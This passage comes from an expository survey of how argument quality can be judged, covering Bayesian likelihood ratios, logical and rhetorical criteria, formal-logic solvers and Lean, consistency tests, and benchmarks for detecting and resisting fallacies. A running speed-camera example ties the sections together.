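Someone who starts at 0.90, perhaps after reading good studies from other countries, should end up 91% sure that the cameras worked. The argument from the town's figures also adds almost nothing for this person, even though its conclusion is probably true. A grader who scored an argument by the final probability would mostly be scoring the prior. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so it is the same in every row, at 4.5 before the comparison with other towns and about 1.1 after it.

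Someone still has to set the likelihoods. A writer who chose them could make almost any argument look strong, and if a judge model chose them, the score would partly measure the model's assumptions about speed cameras. A sensible compromise is to try a range of values and see whether the verdict changes. With a prior of 0.5, raising the likelihood of a large fall without working cameras from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the final belief from 0.60 to 0.50, so people who disagree about the exact likelihood could still agree that the argument is weak.

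The theory can also separate good and bad arguments that share the same wording. "Nobody has proved the additive harmful, so it is safe" is worthless if nobody has tested the additive, since the lack of proof is then equally likely whether it is safe or not. But suppose researchers have run trials that would clear a safe additive 95% of the time and a harmful one only 5% of the time. The same sentence then has a likelihood ratio of 19. (Theorists dispute whether the second argument should still count as a fallacy.)

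### Support and persuasion

An argument can also be good in the sense that it convinces people. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the theories and sorted their criteria into three groups:

- **Logical quality:** the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, as in Johnson and Blair's tests.
- **Rhetorical quality:** the argument persuades its audience, for example through clear language, credibility or emotional appeal.
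- **Dialectical quality:** the argument helps to settle the issue in a way that the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections that one could expect.

Researchers still use this division. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets, repeats several of the definitions word for word, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models compare pairs of arguments on the three qualities. But the three qualities haven't received equal attention. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) trace how dialectical considerations came to dominate the field at the expense of validity and soundness.

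The speed-camera answer would probably score low on logical quality and higher on rhetorical quality, because it is short, clear and full of exact figures. It also does badly on dialectical quality, because it leaves out an obvious comparison with other towns. Adding the neighbouring towns' figures and withdrawing the conclusion would make the answer more useful to the resident, but might also make it less convincing, especially to someone who hoped to hear that the cameras had worked. A judge model that rewarded persuasiveness could then give the worse answer a higher score.

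In practice, people's ratings of support and persuasiveness tend to go together. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 320 short texts from debate websites on a scale from 1 to 3. Across the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative, the correlation between ratings of logical quality and persuasiveness was 0.81.

That figure doesn't show that one can replace the other. The same expert gave both ratings to each text, so a good or bad overall impression could have affected both. The experts also estimated how persuasive a text would be, and nobody measured whether it changed readers' minds. Most of the texts were weak in both respects. Only nine got the top mark for persuasiveness, and only 23 got it for logical quality. Language models can write fluently whether or not their evidence is good, so persuasiveness and logical quality may differ more often in their answers than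 in posts on debate websites.

The same experts gave much lower marks for one part of dialectical quality, the rebuttal of expected objections. On this criterion, 231 of the 304 texts got the lowest mark and only one got the highest, so the speed-camera answer's main fault is evidently common among human writers too.

Whether a score should include persuasiveness depends on what the argument is for. Blair (2004) lists seven uses of argument besides persuasion, including inquiry, teaching and giving the reasons for an official decision. He also separates the standards for an argument's logic from the standards for using it well. Lumer (2026) holds that the standard aim of an argument is to lead someone to a justified belief. The resident who asked whether the cameras worked wants to find out, so the answer shouldn't be scored on persuasiveness. If the council had asked for a campaign leaflet,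 it would be fair to score persuasiveness, though the leaflet's claims would still need support.

### Where the standards disagree

The speed-camera answer is flawed by every standard of support, so it can't show which standard a grader should use. The standards differ more clearly on two other arguments for the same conclusion. The first is circular: "The cameras prevented crashes, so the cameras prevented crashes." The second relies on an expert: "A road-safety engineer with an excellent record has studied the cameras and says that they prevented crashes, so they did."

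| Standard | Circular argument | Expert argument |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Passes | Fails |
| Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | Fails, because someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise | Passes if the resident has good reason to trust the engineer |
| Bayesian strength | None beyond the writer's own reliability | High if the engineer is reliable |
| Persuasiveness | Low for most readers | Depends on whether the audience trusts engineers |

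A checker that tested only validity would score the circular argument higher, but a sensible reader would not. If the cameras did prevent crashes, the circular argument would also be sound.

The expert argument is harder to classify. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches neglect the reliability of an argument's source, and that Bayesian probability can account for it. This criticism is a little unfair to Walton, whose schemes include the appeal to expert opinion. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the engineer would say the cameras worked if they had, and a 10% chance that she would say so if they had not. With a prior of 0.5, her opinion raises the probability that they worked to 0.90, which is higher than it was with the town's figures, even before the comparison with other towns. If she approved of every camera scheme she studied,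 her opinion would not change the probability.

The engineer's word may still be the wrong kind of reason for some purposes. A resident deciding how to vote on the cameras could reasonably rely on it. But if a rival engineer points to the neighbouring towns, repeating that an expert disagrees doesn't answer that specific objection. On the dialectical standard, the same argument could be adequate for the resident but not for the rival.

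The neighbouring towns' figures also affect this argument differently. They give the resident further reason to doubt the engineer only if she hadn't already taken them into account. A grader can't tell how strong the argument is without knowing which figures she used, and the argument doesn't include that information.

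## Can machine logic check an argument written in prose?

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the subject, so a computer can test it. The program that does this, a solver, needs the argument in formal logic, and most arguments are in prose. Checking one therefore takes five steps:

1. Find the premises and the conclusion in the text, a task called argument mining.
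2. Supply the premises that the writer left unstated.
3. Translate everything into formal logic.
4. Give the solver the premises and the opposite of the conclusion, and let it search for a situation in which all of them are true.
5. Read the result. If no such situation exists, the argument is valid and the solver has proved it. If one exists, it is a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

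### The speed-camera argument as formulas

The speed-camera argument needs only three letters:

- **C:** the town installed cameras.
- **F:** its crashes fell afterwards.
- **W:** the cameras prevented crashes.

The premises are C and F, and the conclusion is W. The solver searches for a situation in which C, F and "not W" are all true. It immediately finds one, a town with cameras and fewer crashes where the cameras had no effect, so the argument is invalid.

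A charitable checker might assume that the writer also believed a rule, R: if crashes fall after cameras arrive, the cameras prevented crashes.

R: (C and F) → W

C, F, R and "not W" can't all be true, so the argument is now valid. But R is false as a general rule, because the number of crashes can also fall for other reasons.

Limiting R to this one town doesn't help. In standard logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The town's records show that C and F are true, so R is true exactly when the cameras prevented crashes. A grader has to answer that original question to decide whether to accept R.

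Adding a rule like R as a premise makes any argument valid, including Blair's about the late train. A checker could reject added premises that contradict the stated ones, but a rule like R contradicts them only if the conclusion does. The checker would therefore still accept "The town has a river, so the cameras prevented crashes."

The fact about the neighbouring towns never changes the verdict either. The argument is valid with R and invalid without it, whether or not the text mentions those towns.

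### Finding the premises and the conclusion

Argument mining is difficult even when the writer has stated every part of the argument. In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) tested it with ART, a set of 112,212 multiple-choice questions. They used essays, debates, scientific papers and other texts in which people had already marked the premises, the conclusions and the links between them. For each question, they removed part of an argument and asked a model to pick it out from five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

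| Structure | How the parts connect | GPT-4o's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | A premise supports a conclusion, which may support a further one | 54% |
| Linked | Several premises support a conclusion only in combination | 50% |
| Convergent | Several premises each support a conclusion independently | 53% |
| Divergent | One premise supports several conclusions | 27% |

Confusing linked premises with convergent ones can turn a good argument into a bad one. Suppose a text argues that a town's cameras worked because crashes fell there and did not fall elsewhere. These premises are linked, so the rule that leads to the conclusion should require both. A translator that treated them as convergent would write a separate rule for each, and the drop in the town's crashes would then be enough to prove that the cameras worked.

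GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well do better. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, already scored 42% on one of the hardest tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 32%. Some of the lowest scores probably have little to do with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.2% on the serial questions from one collection, far below chance, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the required format. People don't fully agree about the structure of arguments either. The original annotators' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.6.

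When GPT-4o had to write the missing part itself, it scored 25.8% on 95 examples, mostly because it copied other parts of the text. Agreement between the two experts who graded these answers had a kappa of only 0.44.

ART has an answer key because Gemechu and colleagues removed parts that the writers had stated. If a writer never stated a premise, there is no original to compare a proposed premise with.

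### Fallacies as invalid formulas

*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes NL2FOL, a system that uses a solver to detect fallacies. In one example, someone meets a tall man who loves cheese and concludes that all tall people like cheese. A language model separates the premise from the conclusion and lists the people, things and properties in each. It adds background knowledge, such as that anyone who loves cheese likes it, and writes the argument as a logical formula. The solver then finds a counterexample that fits the premises, in which John and Jane are both tall but only John likes cheese.

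Lalwani and colleagues tested NL2FOL on fallacies from two collections: LOGIC, which comes mostly from quiz websites, and LOGIC-Climate, which comes from climate news. They mixed these with an equal number of valid inferences from a third collection. With GPT-4o as the translator, NL2FOL had an F1 score of 78% on the quiz fallacies and 80% on the climate ones. When asked directly, without a solver, GPT-4o scored 96% on the quiz fallacies, which it may have seen in training, and 58% on the climate ones. On the climate examples, it rarely mistook a valid inference for a fallacy but missed 58% of the fallacies.

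Experts reviewed 100 of NL2FOL's mistakes and traced each to its source.

| Source of the mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong background knowledge | 54% |
| Wrong premise or conclusion | 19% |
| Wrong properties | 13% |
| Badly written formula | 13% |
| Wrong label in the data | 1% |

All but the last are failures to translate prose into logic. NL2FOL rejected the inference that two dogs fighting in a field are outside, because it lacked the premise that a field is outside. It accepted "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet", which LOGIC counts as a fallacy, because its formula was only "if someone is doing something, then someone is doing something".

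When Lalwani and colleagues removed the background knowledge, NL2FOL caught 88% of the fallacies in the quiz test, but 52% of the arguments it flagged were fallacies. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 81% of the valid inferences. With background knowledge, it flagged about 26% of them. A checker will reject most good arguments if it supplies no unstated premises, but it can accept any argument if there is no limit on the premises it supplies.

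Perfect translation would not solve the problem, because an invalid argument isn't necessarily a fallacy. The valid examples in the test were simple inferences about everyday scenes, like the one about the dogs. None was a strong argument that falls short of proof, like the one about the punctual bus. A solver would find a counterexample to the bus argument too. Conversely, a solver with an accurate translation would accept circular arguments as valid, though LOGIC lists them as fallacies.

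### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

A solver can also check a model's chain of thought. *SymStep* (2026) recounts that two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, translated a whole problem into logic at once. Newer systems check each step separately. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning, and each conclusion that passes becomes a premise for later steps.

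*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to supply missing premises. In the paper's example, the step being checked is that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step passes. If VeriCoT can't find a suitable premise, it marks the step as ungrounded. It also flags steps that contradict earlier ones and steps it can't translate into logic.

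Even this simple premise leaves out something a reader would assume. It sets only an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age, so he could still be 15 or younger. Feng and colleagues write that the premise would contradict a claim that Charlie is at most 15, but a strict solver would label that claim unproven.

They tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax-law questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model.

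| Questions | Correct answers overall | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers among passes | Passes without added premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 3.3% |
| Biomedical | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 2.9% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 0.6% |

A pass from VeriCoT was a good sign that an answer was correct for the logic puzzles, which contain all the facts and rules they need, but it meant little for the biomedical questions. A failure was even less informative. In tax law, VeriCoT failed the reasoning behind about five in six of the correct answers. These figures compare its verdicts with whether the final answers were correct, and a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning.

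A pass shows only that the added premises are sufficient. Feng and colleagues point out that one of them could be false, such as "the sky is purple". They therefore had a judge model review the premises, and it accepted between 84% and 93% of those based on common sense. The difficult question in the speed-camera argument is whether to accept R. The solver doesn't test that, so the result would depend on the judge model.

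*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate bad reasoning from bad translation. It translates the reasoning twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. A large difference between the two suggests a translation error. Before this audit, 46.6% of cases failed. Translation errors accounted for 43% of those failures (20.1% of all cases), and programs that failed to run accounted for another 5.5% of all cases. Repeated corrections removed nearly all the translation errors and helped raise the pass rate from 53.4% to 81.4%.

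That count of translation errors covers code with faulty syntax. Code that runs but has the wrong meaning is harder to detect, especially since one model writes both versions and could make the same mistake twice. On 240 human-checked examples, SymDiag's F1 score for detecting flawed reasoning was 70.7%. This was higher than the score of any method it was compared with, but low for a method that relies on formal proof.

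### Proofs that assume their own rules

In *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most of the proofs that passed a machine check supported conclusions that disagreed with human judgment. Fifteen models named the fallacies, if any, in 107 statements from LOGIC-Climate and explained their choices. ForEx translated each explanation into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Depending on the model, 90% to 98% of the labels came with a proof that passed, but only 18% to 23% both passed and matched a human label.

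One statement was "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now." A model might call this a faulty generalisation because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. The Lean version contains a rule that anything fitting this description is a faulty generalisation, and it assumes that the statement fits, so Lean confirms that the label follows. Lean would also confirm that the statement is circular if it were given a rule that all vague statements are circular. Such a rule has the same function as R in the speed-camera argument.

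Passing the check also didn't distinguish labels that matched a human label from those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations passed for 96% of the labels that matched and, excluding cases where the model found no fallacy, for 96% of those that didn't.

The low match rate doesn't mean the models were wrong four times out of five. They could give up to three labels per statement, but 72% of the statements had only one human label. Some human labels are also hard to defend without more context. For example, one annotator chose "intentional fallacy" for a sentence that says only where a man works.

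### Why proof checking works in mathematics

Lean is much more useful in mathematics, where a proof normally rests on agreed axioms and definitions, and an author can't add a rule just because the proof needs it. Validity is also the right standard there, because no later discovery can weaken a theorem the way the neighbouring towns' figures weaken the case for the cameras. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to check its steps by hand. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians can therefore build on work by people they don't know.

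In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, stresses that someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version uses "natural numbers" instead of positive whole numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

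Lean accepts the careless version as a well-formed statement but would not accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can pass. The code may also prove a different result from the one in the paper's title. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

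Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author of the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

Once a mathematician has confirmed that a formal statement and its definitions match the intended theorem, Lean can check the proof. Someone who translates an argument about speed cameras into formal logic must also check every premise, and no agreed library defines what it means for a camera to prevent a crash.

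### Consistency tests

Another approach leaves the argument in prose and checks whether a model's judgments fit together. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, do this with ACCoRD, one of the tests in that index. It covers questions that are hard to settle by experiment or proof, such as those in philosophy. For example, it asks one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of A and B together. The two can't both be true unless A is, so the first probability must not be smaller:

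P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the cameras prevented crashes, and a 70% chance both that they prevented crashes and that the council will keep the cameras. At least one of these answers must be wrong, and a tester can tell without knowing anything about the cameras.

ACCoRD has 18 types of constraint, which concern either probabilities or preferences. Models generated nearly 14,000 individual constraints, but the index counts only the 567 that researchers checked and approved. The human check matters because a test is fair only if the assumed relationship between the statements really holds.

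*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also sets a lower limit on the joint probability:

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.8, its answer for both together has to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. A related check applies when A implies B, so that A can't be more probable than B. If a model breaks this rule, the size of the violation is:

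violation = (P(A) − P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(B)(1 − P(B)) + β)

Here β is a small constant. If we ignore it, answers of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B give a violation of 0.14, while 0.11 and 0.01 give 0.30. Both pairs differ by 0.10, but the violation is larger near zero, where that gap separates an unlikely claim from an almost impossible one.

ProbCT, in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), tests other relations, including negation (exactly one of a statement and its opposite is true), implication, mutual exclusivity and transitivity. Transitivity means that if a relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C.

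Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that answered 50% to every question would satisfy P(A) ≥ P(A and B). So would a model that gave 95% to "the cameras worked" and 90% to "the cameras worked and the council will keep them", even if the cameras had done nothing. Inconsistency is more informative, and Cooper and colleagues treat it as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning on the questions where it appears. But these tests score the model's answers to a set of questions, not the argument in any one answer.

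To test the argument more directly, a tester could also ask a model for its prior and likelihoods, then check its final belief against Bayes' rule. If the model gave the earlier estimates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 but answered 0.82 instead of 0.53, its answer would be inconsistent with its own numbers. But a model that didn't know about the neighbouring towns might give 0.2 instead of 0.8, and then its answer of 0.82 would be consistent.

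## Can fallacies be detected and counted reliably?

A list of fallacies seems to suit prose better than a solver does, because each entry describes a specific mistake that people make in ordinary arguments. The mistake in the speed-camera answer, for example, is listed as *post hoc*. If a program could recognise such mistakes reliably, it could score a model by the share of its arguments that contain a fallacy.

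Researchers have set language models four different tasks involving fallacies, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Task | What the model has to do | With the speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Say which fallacy a text contains, given that it contains one | Label the answer *post hoc* |
| Finding | Decide whether a text contains a fallacy | Flag the answer, but pass a sound argument about cameras |
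| Resisting | Keep a correct view when someone attacks it with a fallacy | Maintain that the town's figures don't settle the matter when a user insists that they do |
| Avoiding | Write an argument that contains no fallacy | Answer the resident without inferring a cause from timing alone |

Of the three skills, only avoiding fallacies concerns the model's own arguments. Naming and finding fallacies matter because a person or a program has to find the fallacies in those arguments before they can be counted.

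### Naming a fallacy

The usual test of naming fallacies is LOGIC, the collection from quiz and study websites. It has 2,449 short examples in 13 classes, and every example is a fallacy. Some classes combine several mistakes. "Hasty generalisation" includes slippery slopes, and "intentional fallacy" includes shifting the burden of proof and moving the goalposts.

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) improved scores on LOGIC by giving models typical patterns for each class of fallacy. One model explained why each training example was fallacious. Another turned the examples and explanations into three to six patterns per class, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." The patterns keep wording that signals the fallacy as well as its logical structure. The table compares these patterns with a list of fallacy names alone and with standard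 logical forms from a reference website.

| Model | Names only | Standard logical forms | Extracted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 65.4% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 61.7% | 63.2% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7% | 63.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.8% | 60.2% | 64.5% |

Models also scored about nine points higher when the prompt included the training examples most similar to the text in question instead of random ones. This suggests many quiz examples resemble each other, so models may do well on LOGIC partly by matching a text to a familiar example.

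*Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) instead broke the definitions of 232 fallacies into series of yes-or-no questions. For *post hoc*, the questions might be whether the text claims that one event caused another, and whether its only reason is that the supposed cause came first. Performance rose by 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 3.4% for both GPT-4o and o4-mini.

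In the basic version, the model had to return the first fallacy whose steps all matched, so a text that fit two definitions got whichever label came earlier in the list. Another version also made the model check related fallacies. Wang, Bansal and colleagues identified related fallacies from the models' errors on the same 232 statements they used for testing, so any gain from this check may not carry over to new texts.

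Naming fallacies is much harder outside quiz examples. In *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tests, the best score on LOGIC was 0.51, but the best on US election debates was 0.13. Some errors had little to do with logic. Qwen3-32B, for example, went through one candidate fallacy after another and stopped before giving an answer.

### Finding a fallacy among sound arguments

A grader of open-ended output doesn't know in advance whether an argument is fallacious, so it has to find fallacies as well as name them. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026*, a competition for research teams, scored the two tasks separately on arguments from Reddit. In the official results, the best F1 score for naming which of eight fallacies an argument contained was 0.86 (Touché, 2026). The same team scored 0.75 for finding fallacies, and the best score by any team was 0.81. Guessing would score about 0.5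 for finding and about 0.12 for naming, so the difference in difficulty is larger than the difference in scores.

Scores for finding fallacies rose to 0.96 on an "enhanced" version of the arguments, but these scores are probably misleading. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 on that version, which suggests that the rewriting left clues to the right label in the wording.

In political debates, systems also scored higher at naming fallacies than at finding them. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (2025) reports best text-only scores of 0.49 for naming and 0.34 for finding, though only five teams took part.

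*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) offers a convincing explanation. Many fallacies are misuses of a legitimate argumentation scheme. For example, an appeal to expert opinion about the climate is reasonable if it cites a climatologist and fallacious if it cites a talk-show host. A detector therefore has to judge how an argument uses its scheme. But a dataset tests this only if it contains sound arguments that use the same schemes as its fallacies, and such arguments are rare. Two annotators found only three among 183 texts from the "no fallacy" classes of four datasets.

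One of those datasets, CoCoLoFa, has 7,706 comments that crowd workers wrote on news articles with help from a language model. Each comment contains one of eight fallacies or none. *Post hoc* is not among the eight, so a detector trained on CoCoLoFa has no label for the speed-camera answer. It does have a label, appeal to authority, for the argument that the cameras worked because a road-safety engineer with an excellent record says so.

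Singh and colleagues tested whether detectors can recognise the proper use of a scheme. For each fallacious comment, a language model wrote two new arguments on the same topic and of similar length, both meant to be sound, with one using the fallacy's scheme correctly and the other using a different scheme. A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa wrongly flagged 16.6% of the dataset's own sound comments, but 58.9% of the new arguments that used a fallacy's scheme correctly. It labelled the arguments with a different scheme as that scheme's fallacy 85.9% of the time, and as the original fallacy 0.4% of the time. The classifier had learned to recognise the scheme but not its misuse, so it would probably flag the engineer's argument however well qualified she was.

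Three annotators who hadn't seen the classifier's verdicts judged 72 of the new arguments that used a fallacy's scheme, and confirmed that 67 were sound, as intended. The classifier made the same mistake on comments that people had written, flagging seven of 13 that used a fallacy's scheme correctly, compared with 21 of 110 sound comments that used none of these schemes. Singh and colleagues warn that the 58.9% doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use, since it depends partly on how they generated the arguments.

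Newer language models had a milder form of the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24.1% of ordinary sound comments and 37.6% of the sound arguments that used a fallacy's scheme. For Qwen3.6-27B, the two rates were almost equal, at about 33%, though its labels still tended to follow the scheme. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if they could reason. But when Singh and colleagues asked only whether there was a fallacy, not which one, both Claude models flagged the arguments with a fallacy's scheme less often than ordinary comments.

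Training can reduce false alarms. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, added 703 pairs of arguments to CoCoLoFa's training data. In one pair, the first argument blames a plant's death on two weeks without sunlight, and the second blames it on rock music played nearby. On 300 examples, mostly from Reddit, the share of sound arguments that the detector flagged as fallacious fell from 64% to 26.7%. Its F1 score on CoCoLoFa barely changed, from 86.2% to 86.6%, so testing on that dataset alone would have missed both the problem and the improvement. About 60% of the sound Reddit arguments contained phrases such as "experts say" that might mislead a detector, so both false-alarm rates are probably higher than on ordinary text.

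With carefully written prompts, two Llama models had F1 scores of 90% to 94% on the same examples. When simply asked whether an argument had a fallacy, they flagged 54% to 74% of the sound ones. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) reports the same tendency in nine other models, which missed almost no fallacies but flagged many sound arguments. A model prompted to look for fallacies can probably match almost any argument to a named one.

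### How well people agree about fallacies

People supply the correct answers in all these tests, and they often disagree. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) collects the agreement figures from earlier studies.

| What the annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Labelled fallacies in US political debates | Alpha of 0.46 to 0.60 |
| Checked Reddit comments for one fallacy at a time | Kappa of 0.515 (0.38 to 0.64, depending on the fallacy) |
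| Identified personal attacks only | Kappa of 0.79 |
| Marked propaganda techniques in news articles | Gamma (a similar coefficient for marked passages) of 0.26, or 0.60 after discussion |

Agreement was highest for personal attacks, which are often visible in the wording. Deciding whether evidence is too weak for a conclusion requires knowledge of the subject, which varies among annotators. Helwe and colleagues give the example of a warning that people who don't use disinfectant will get Covid-19. Annotators may read this as sensible advice if they think the virus spreads through contaminated surfaces, or as an appeal to fear if they know it doesn't.

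Discussion raised agreement from 0.26 to 0.60, but two new annotators might not reach the same labels. In MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues kept reasonable disagreements instead. They combined existing datasets and labelled 200 texts themselves, finding 260 fallacies. If several labels are defensible for one passage, the answer key accepts any of them.

One text argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. The key accepts both "false causality" and "causal oversimplification", since a past win may help a candidate without being enough to secure another. The scoring also gives partial credit for finding part of a passage:

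match = (sentences in both the model's passage and the key's / h) × L

Here L is 1 if the key includes the model's label and 0 if it doesn't. For precision, h is the number of sentences the model marked, and for recall it is the number marked in the key. Suppose a fallacy covers two sentences and the key includes both false causality and causal oversimplification as correct labels. A model that marks only the second sentence and labels it false causality has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.67. If the key included only causal oversimplification, the model would score zero.

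The key can also list "no fallacy" as one of the acceptable answers, so a model isn't penalized for leaving the passage unmarked. This is fair to the model, but it means the text has no single correct number of fallacies. If a text has ten labelled passages and three are optional, any count from seven to ten is acceptable. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a newer Italian competition that also allows overlapping labels, with 20 types of fallacy in social media posts.

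People's judgments can also depend on things unrelated to the reasoning. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people were much more forgiving of bad reasoning when a label attributed it to a human. They rated the logic of fallacious comments only 0.42 points lower than that of sound ones when the comments were labeled as human-written, compared with 1.28 points when they were labeled as AI-written and 1.47 when they had no label. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people were worse at detecting fallacies in arguments that a language model had rewritten in more emotional language.

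### Resisting a fallacy in conversation

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) had one model try to persuade another. It reported that fallacious arguments wrongly convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than logical ones did, and GPT-4 69% more often. But many of the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether the school day should be longer, so being persuaded wasn't necessarily a mistake.

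LoFa, a benchmark that Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry*, describe, avoids this problem by using 1,952 questions with known answers. It has 19,492 arguments for wrong answers, covering ten types of fallacy. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as which element is the most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test continues only if the answer is correct.
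2. The model sees a bare false claim, in this case that the element is silicon. If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. The model reads up to three fallacious arguments for the same claim and answers the original question again after each one.

The resistance score after k arguments is:

LFR@k = R / V

V is the number of questions that reach the third step, and R is the number of those on which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after k arguments. Expressing uncertainty does not count as switching. If a model knows the answers to 80 questions, rejects the bare claim on 60 of them, and has not switched on 45 of those 60 after three arguments, its LFR@3 is 45/60, or 75%.

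The table gives LFR@3 for the three strongest models, averaged over four sets of questions. (The published averages for GPT-4 repeat its results on one set for eight of the ten fallacies, so the GPT-4 column here comes from the separate results.)

| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation (shifting the meaning of a word) | 29% | 80% | 87% |
| Straw man (distorting the opposing view) | 57% | 78% | 85% |
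| False dilemma | 74% | 84% | 91% |
| Appeal to authority | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Hasty generalisation | 85% | 88% | 94% |
| False cause | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| Slippery slope | 88% | 91% | 88% |
| Red herring (changing the subject) | 89% | 91% | 95% |
| Personal attack | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Circular reasoning | 93% | 89% | 93% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to distraction and distortion than to weak evidence. The results support this for equivocation and straw men, but all three models usually resisted red herrings, the clearest case of distraction. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions, but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority.

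All the tested models are old, and the scores don't isolate the effect of fallacious reasoning. Shen and colleagues built the arguments from true facts taken from Wikipedia and false ones invented by a model. A tested model that changes its answer may have accepted a bad inference or made a reasonable one from an invented fact. The second step removes questions on which a bare claim is enough to change the model's answer, but an argument with invented details is more convincing than a bare claim. A fairer comparison would use the same invented facts in an argument without the fallacy.

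The third step also uses different questions for different models. A model that readily accepts bare claims does not reach this step on the questions where its knowledge is weakest, so its resistance score covers only the questions it answers most confidently.

### Fallacies in models' own arguments

Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, counted the fallacies in arguments that models wrote. They asked each model for a short argument for or against each of 100 topics, and GPT-4 checked every argument for 13 types of fallacy. They then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to avoid fallacies, defined them and gave two examples.

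| Model | Fallacious, plain prompt | Fallacious, prompt about fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B with access to Wikipedia | 37% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 21% |

Mouchel and colleagues also trained Llama 2 and Mistral to prefer sound arguments to fallacious ones, and to recognise the type of each fallacy. On 400 topics, this reduced Llama's fallacy rate from 34.5% to 17% and Mistral's from 32.5% to 19.5%, compared with versions trained only on sample arguments. Llama's improvement came from making fewer faulty generalisations, which fell from 27.5% to 7%. On 100 topics from another debate collection, Llama's fallacy rate fell only from 58% to 45%, and faulty generalisations didn't fall.

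These models are too old for the rates to describe current ones. The sample arguments were also unusually short, at 5 to 20 words, which left little room for evidence. Almost any general claim that short could count as a faulty generalisation.

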